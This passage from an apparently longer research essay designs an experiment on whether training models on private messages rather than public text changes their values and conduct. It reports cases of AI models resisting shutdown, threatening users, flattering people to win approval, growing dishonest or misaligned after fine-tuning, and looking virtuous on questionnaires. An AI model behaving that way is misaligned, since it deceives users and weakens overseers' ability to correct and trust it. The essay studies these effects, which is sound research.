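| Thanks | The user thinks the task is done, or is being polite | The task may have failed without the user knowing |
| Thumbs down | Something went wrong | The reply may have been an unwelcome truth or a proper refusal |
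| Complaint that names a fault | What to change | The user may be mistaken or have unusual tastes |
| A later return, edit or cancellation | How things turned out | It comes late, and often never reaches the developer |

Complaints are the safest of these when they are about mistakes that someone can check, such as a broken program or an ignored instruction. A developer can run the program before using the complaint. Nobody can check in the same way whether a chatbot was right to say that a boyfriend had overreacted, so a complaint about that may reflect only the user's displeasure.

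After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people come to resent flattery, but return visits are a poor measure of long-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to use the chatbot in their second week. A model that flatters people could get both more hearts and more return visits.

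Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do later, since if a customer thanks a shop assistant but then returns the shoes, the return is better evidence of what the customer thought than the thanks. This would suit shopping and office work better than personal advice. If people stop believing the hospital story a week later, the man may never tell the chatbot, and the developer will have only his thumbs up.

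## How to run a test that would answer the question

No experiment has varied the audience of the training text while holding everything else fixed. A university laboratory could run one with small open models. It would train several groups of copies that differ only in the text they learn from, then compare what the copies recommend and do.

### The arms

The researcher continues pretraining separate copies of one base model, each on one of four kinds of text, using the same number of tokens and the same settings.

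| | Written for strangers | Kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Monologue | Blog posts | Diaries |
| Dialogue | Open forum threads | Private messages |

Comparing forum threads with private messages tests the hypothesis most directly. Comparing blogs with diaries shows whether privacy still matters when nobody is replying.

In dialogue, the researcher can also choose whose words the model learns. If every exchange has one person asking for advice and another giving it, the researcher can add two versions of each dialogue arm, one trained only on the asker's words and the other only on the adviser's. Each version still sees the other person's words as context. If only the models that learn the askers' words become more willing to help with lies, a developer could still use the messages by training on the advisers' words and keeping the askers' words as context.

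The test needs more arms to separate the effect of register from that of content. For these arms, a language model rewrites the private messages as formal public prose and the forum posts as casual messages, keeping every request, admission and recommendation. For example, "Ugh, yeah, you have to tell her" becomes "It would be best to inform her." If models trained on the formal version of the messages give the same advice as models trained on the originals, the content caused the change. If their advice moves towards that of models trained on the original forum posts, the register caused it.

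A model that rewrites a text also leaves traces of itself in it, so the test should include a version of each text that the same model has paraphrased without changing the register. People should check a sample of the rewrites for changes to the advice, because the rewriting in the warmth experiments added reassurance as well as friendlier wording.

The test also needs two controls, one trained on additional ordinary pretraining text and the other on text that the base model wrote itself. The second shows what the training procedure does without new material. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used a similar control to the second in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Fine-tuning on harmless questions and answers made two small models more willing to fulfil harmful requests, but the increase was much smaller when one of them was trained on its own answers to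 the same questions.

That makes 14 arms. A researcher with less money should begin with six: the two main dialogue arms and their four rewrites. The researcher then puts every copy through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, and tests it before and after, since this later training may erase any difference between the arms.

The researcher should also save copies of each model during training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure computer code, which can make a model express harmful views on unrelated subjects. In one run, a DeepSeek model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, but it became measurably more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code only after that. If private messages are easier to learn than forum posts, the same number of steps could overtrain one arm and not the other.

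### Finding matched text

The ideal data would be a public post and a private message by the same person about the same event, such as an online review of a landlord and a text to a sister about him that week. Nobody seems to have published a large collection like this, but Aston University's *The 100 idiolects project* (2021) comes fairly close on a smaller scale. It holds essays, emails, text messages, business memos and interviews from 112 of the university's students.

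The corpus can't supply a pretraining mix, but it might be enough for a pilot, since Wu and colleagues changed models' outlook with only about 343 short replies. The essays are an imperfect stand-in for public text because students write them for a grader rather than for strangers.

Using the same authors doesn't make the texts similar. *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2022* (Stamatatos, Kestemont and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition in which software judged whether two texts of different types, such as an email and an essay, had the same author. The best system scored 0.60 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A student's style apparently changes so much between types of text that matching authors leaves most of the difference in register, so the test needs the rewritten arms.

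Length also differs greatly. The essays in that competition averaged more than 10,000 characters, while the text messages reached about 600 only after the organisers had joined several together. A researcher should match the total number of tokens and the length of each training sample, without splitting conversations.

If the same people can't supply both the private and the public text, the two groups of authors should at least match in age, country and occupation, and perhaps in moral outlook. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) uses 107,798 Facebook posts by 2,691 people who completed a questionnaire about their moral values. If people who donate messages completed the same questionnaire, the researcher could choose public authors with similar scores. The two sets of text should also come from the same period, because messages from 2020 and forum posts from 2025 differ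 in the news they discuss, the slang they use and how much of the text a chatbot wrote.

People may discuss debts and affairs mostly in private, so matching the private sample to public text by topic would drop many of those conversations. The matched arms show how privacy changes what people write about the same subject. But a developer who buys a private archive also gets its mix of subjects, so an extra pair of unmatched arms would be more informative about whether to buy one.

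### Consent and anonymisation

*Corpus linguistics and ethics*, a chapter on building collections of text, notes how little its field has written about the ethics of doing so, and discusses consent and the blurred line between public and private. Training a model on the text adds the problem that nobody can easily take a message back out. A workable procedure would be:

1. Ask for messages that people have already sent. Someone who writes a new message for a study knows that a researcher will read it.
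2. Get consent from everyone in the conversation. Dropping the words of a person who refuses turns a dialogue into half of one, which changes the experiment.
3. Let donors withhold any message, but ask them to run software on their own device that counts the withheld messages by topic.
4. Replace names, addresses and other identifying details, then have a person check the result.
5. Set a deadline for withdrawing before training starts, and don't release the trained models, because a model can repeat personal details that it memorised.

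Anonymising the text could affect the result. The authorship competition used text in which people had replaced names and places with placeholder tags. A model trained on such text may learn to write the tags. If private messages mention more people than forum posts do, the tags will also be more common in the private-message arm.

Replacing a name with a tag can also remove moral information. "Don't tell [name]" could be about a surprise party or a fraud, and it matters whether the person is a sister or an auditor. Consistent invented names within each conversation would preserve more of the meaning, especially if the person's role is left in. The researcher should anonymise both arms the same way. Because the forum posts are already public, the researcher could also train another model on the original posts to measure the effect of anonymisation alone.

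### What a model professes and what it does

A questionnaire may mismeasure a model's values, because models tend to give answers that make them look good. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave models a 100-item personality test and varied how many questions appeared in each prompt. With 20 questions per prompt instead of one, GPT-4 scored higher on agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and extraversion, and lower on neuroticism. The average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 88th percentile. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test shifted its answers even when the prompt held a single question. Wording the questions in reverse roughly halved the effect.

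This complicates a test of private text, because training on frank messages could stop a model from presenting itself well without changing how it treats anyone. It would then look worse on a questionnaire but behave as before. The shift that Salecha and colleagues found could also be useful. If models learn to make themselves look virtuous from people who do so in public text, models trained on private text should change their answers less when asked twenty questions rather than one.

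Psychologists often get more honest answers from people by hiding the purpose of a question inside a story, but this doesn't seem to work on models. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave people and 11 models short descriptions of a tenant, worker, job applicant or immigrant, varying details such as religion and gender. The human participants in Germany felt more distant from Muslims and people from mostly Muslim countries, but some models rated people from Syria more favourably than people from Poland or Ukraine. Bias against marginalised groups still appeared in less explicit tasks. Weeber and colleagues suspect that naming a marginalised group triggers behaviour the models learned in post-training.

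The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites evidence that models avoid endorsing values such as hedonism when asked directly but reveal them in response to indirect prompts. So the test probably needs prompts that give no hint that they are testing for a particular value.

Models' stated values also don't reliably predict their choices. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models how far they agreed with 56 values in 132 scenarios, such as health in Nigeria, then had them choose between an action that fitted the value and one that didn't. Agreement between the models' ratings and their choices, scored from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini.

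These low scores make the gap look larger than it is because they leave out the many cases in which a model both endorsed a value and acted on it. GPT-4o-mini's choices contradicted its stated position in only 15.5% of cases. The "actions" were also options on a list, so choosing one is still rather like answering a questionnaire.

A questionnaire alone can't show that training on private conversation changed a model's conduct, because a model's answers may not match what it does. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares models' stated values with dialogue they wrote in 4,941 scenarios, and reports a gap that remains even when the models reason explicitly first. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) finds only a modest match between questionnaire answers and choices in scenarios, for people as well as models.

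A better test asks about the same value in several ways. For honesty, it could use the man who forgot his sister's birthday.

| What it measures | What the model does | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| Professed value | Says whether inventing an illness is an acceptable excuse | Acceptable, unacceptable or no clear answer |
| Advice | Tells the man how to reply to his sister | Whether it recommends the lie |
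| Help | Answers his request for the hospital story | Whether it writes the story |
| Its own conduct | Explains to a simulated colleague why it missed a deadline | Whether the explanation matches the record |

Refusals and neutral answers need their own category, because fine-tuning on WildChat changed those most. For sycophancy, the researcher should measure how much an objection changes the model's confidence, as well as whether it changes the model's answer.

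Base models often can't follow instructions, so the test needs a format that doesn't rely on them. Schreiber and Goldstein used 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", which both base models and assistants can complete.

The test should measure register separately from values. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tracks 101 features of models' writing, including layout, syntax and how they express a stance, and counts a change as replicated only if it appears in all three training runs. If the private arm's writing changes on many such features but its advice and conduct stay the same, the training changed only the model's register.

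### Why one prompt format is not enough

A model can express different values depending on what it is writing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices to make while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. One set of questions asked which of two countries was better in some respect, such as having "cooler people". The models' choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between two of these settings. In the model used to check for noise, rewording the question produced a significant difference in 10% of comparisons, and changing the randomness of the answers did so in 5%.

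In another set of questions, the models chose between outcomes such as saving lives, receiving money or preventing an AI's shutdown. The overall order barely changed, but 61% of the outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two settings. In a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for none of them in a news article, in a Reddit post or with no task.

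The bare question was itself an unusual setting. It produced formal, hedged reasoning, most like the reasoning in the school essay, and some of the largest differences in ranking from the other settings. If training on private messages changes a model's values only when it writes casually, a researcher who asks bare questions could miss the change.

None of those five settings was private, so the test should add one, such as helping a user text a friend. If the model trained on private conversation gives different advice only there, it has probably just learned what people say in messages. This could still matter to a developer whose users mostly want help with personal messages. If the advice also differs in news articles and school essays, the effect is much broader.

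### How many questions and training runs

A new test should be able to detect a change about as small as the one that followed the negative documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment. Suppose the public arm makes the worse choice 45% of the time and the private arm 50%. The number of questions needed in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The value of $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no difference. The value of $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means detecting a real difference of this size four times in five. So

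$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.2475+0.25)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}560.$$

This assumes that each arm gets different questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, because some questions are hard for every model. If the arms' scores correlate at 0.5, about 780 shared questions are enough.

The questions must also be independent. Rewording 156 dilemmas ten times each doesn't produce 1,560 independent questions, and putting the same dilemma in several settings creates the same problem. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the true margin of error was about three times the margin calculated as if the questions were unrelated. Reducing it to the calculated margin would take roughly nine times as many questions. Asking the same question repeatedly averages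 out randomness in a model's answers but doesn't replace new questions.

Adding test questions can't correct for an unlucky training run. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) built datasets to improve a model's reasoning in Greek. They then trained one version three times, changing only the seed, which sets the random starting values and the order of the data. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a larger spread than any difference they had found between datasets.

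The problem affects safety tests too. In the most variable case that Fraser and colleagues report, training on the same data with five seeds gave models that fulfilled 73% to 82% of harmful requests. In the insecure-code experiment, three of 12 open models became significantly more misaligned with one seed but not with the other. A researcher who trained one model per arm could easily mistake differences like these for an effect of private text.

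The number of runs needed in each arm is

$$R = 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Detecting a five-point difference with 80% power would then take 13 runs per arm. With a standard deviation of 2 points it would take only about three. Their estimate comes from three runs of a different kind of test, so a pilot should train one arm at least five times and measure the spread.

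Each calculation also ignores the other source of error. With 1,560 separate questions and 13 runs in each arm, the power could be as low as about 50%. Using 3,000 shared questions and 17 runs per arm would bring it back to roughly 80%, assuming the same correlation and spread as before. The six most important arms would then need 102 runs, which is affordable if the models are small and the training is short, but not if each model is pretrained from scratch. The first test should therefore add the text late in training.

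### Side effects that nobody predicts

The test questions may miss what the private text changes. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used automated searches to find 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary training data but produce one of eight unexpected behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user. One of these datasets consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

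Machine learning researchers then read some of the datasets and predicted the effects. In 63% of cases they named a behaviour that the dataset produced, compared with 50% for guessing. A recent OpenAI model scored 86%. Many datasets produced several behaviours, and when only the intended one counted, people scored 21% and the model scored 57%, while guessing would have scored 12.5%. The model scored well partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of these datasets caused.

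These searches kept only datasets that had an effect, so they don't show how often an ordinary archive would have one. But such effects do occur outside the laboratory. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a business skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest. Anyone training a model on a company's sales emails should check whether it becomes more dishonest too.

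Before training, the researcher should have a strong model read samples from each arm and list the changes it expects, and record those predictions. After training, the researcher should test a broad range of behaviours, both those predicted and those unrelated to the hypothesis. Any unexpected change should be checked with new training runs, because some side effects that Ye and colleagues found disappeared when they trained on the same dataset again.

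### How the test could mislead

If the researcher includes chatbot logs in the comparison, the model could learn the chatbot's habits, and the researcher could mistake them for an effect of private conversation. Messages between people can cause other problems.

| Problem | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One chatbot wrote every assistant turn | Replacing its replies with another model's changes the result, though the users' words stay the same | Use replies from several models |
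| Only people with little to hide donated messages | Donors withheld many messages about money, sex or conflict | Report the withheld topics and limit the conclusion to what people shared |
| The judge prefers polished writing | It scores the same decision differently in formal and casual wording | Score decisions with fixed rules and have people check a sample |
| Filters removed the candid material | They deleted more from the private arm, and a looser filter changes the result | Apply one filter to both arms and publish what it removed |
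| Training made the model less competent | It also fails easy questions, or changes its choice when the options swap places | Include questions with an obvious answer and present both orders |

A language model that judges answers can be consistent without being right. Schreiber and Goldstein found that their judge gave identical scores 94% of the time when it scored the same answers again, but its agreement with a second model was only moderate (0.65, where 1 is perfect). In a test of private text, both judges might also favor formal prose. Having them score the casual and formal versions of "tell her" before any real answers would reveal this.

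A loss of competence is especially easy to mistake for a change in values when each question has two options. A model choosing at random makes the worse choice half the time, so a rise in worse choices from 45% to 50% could just mean that training on short, fragmentary messages made the model worse at understanding the questions.
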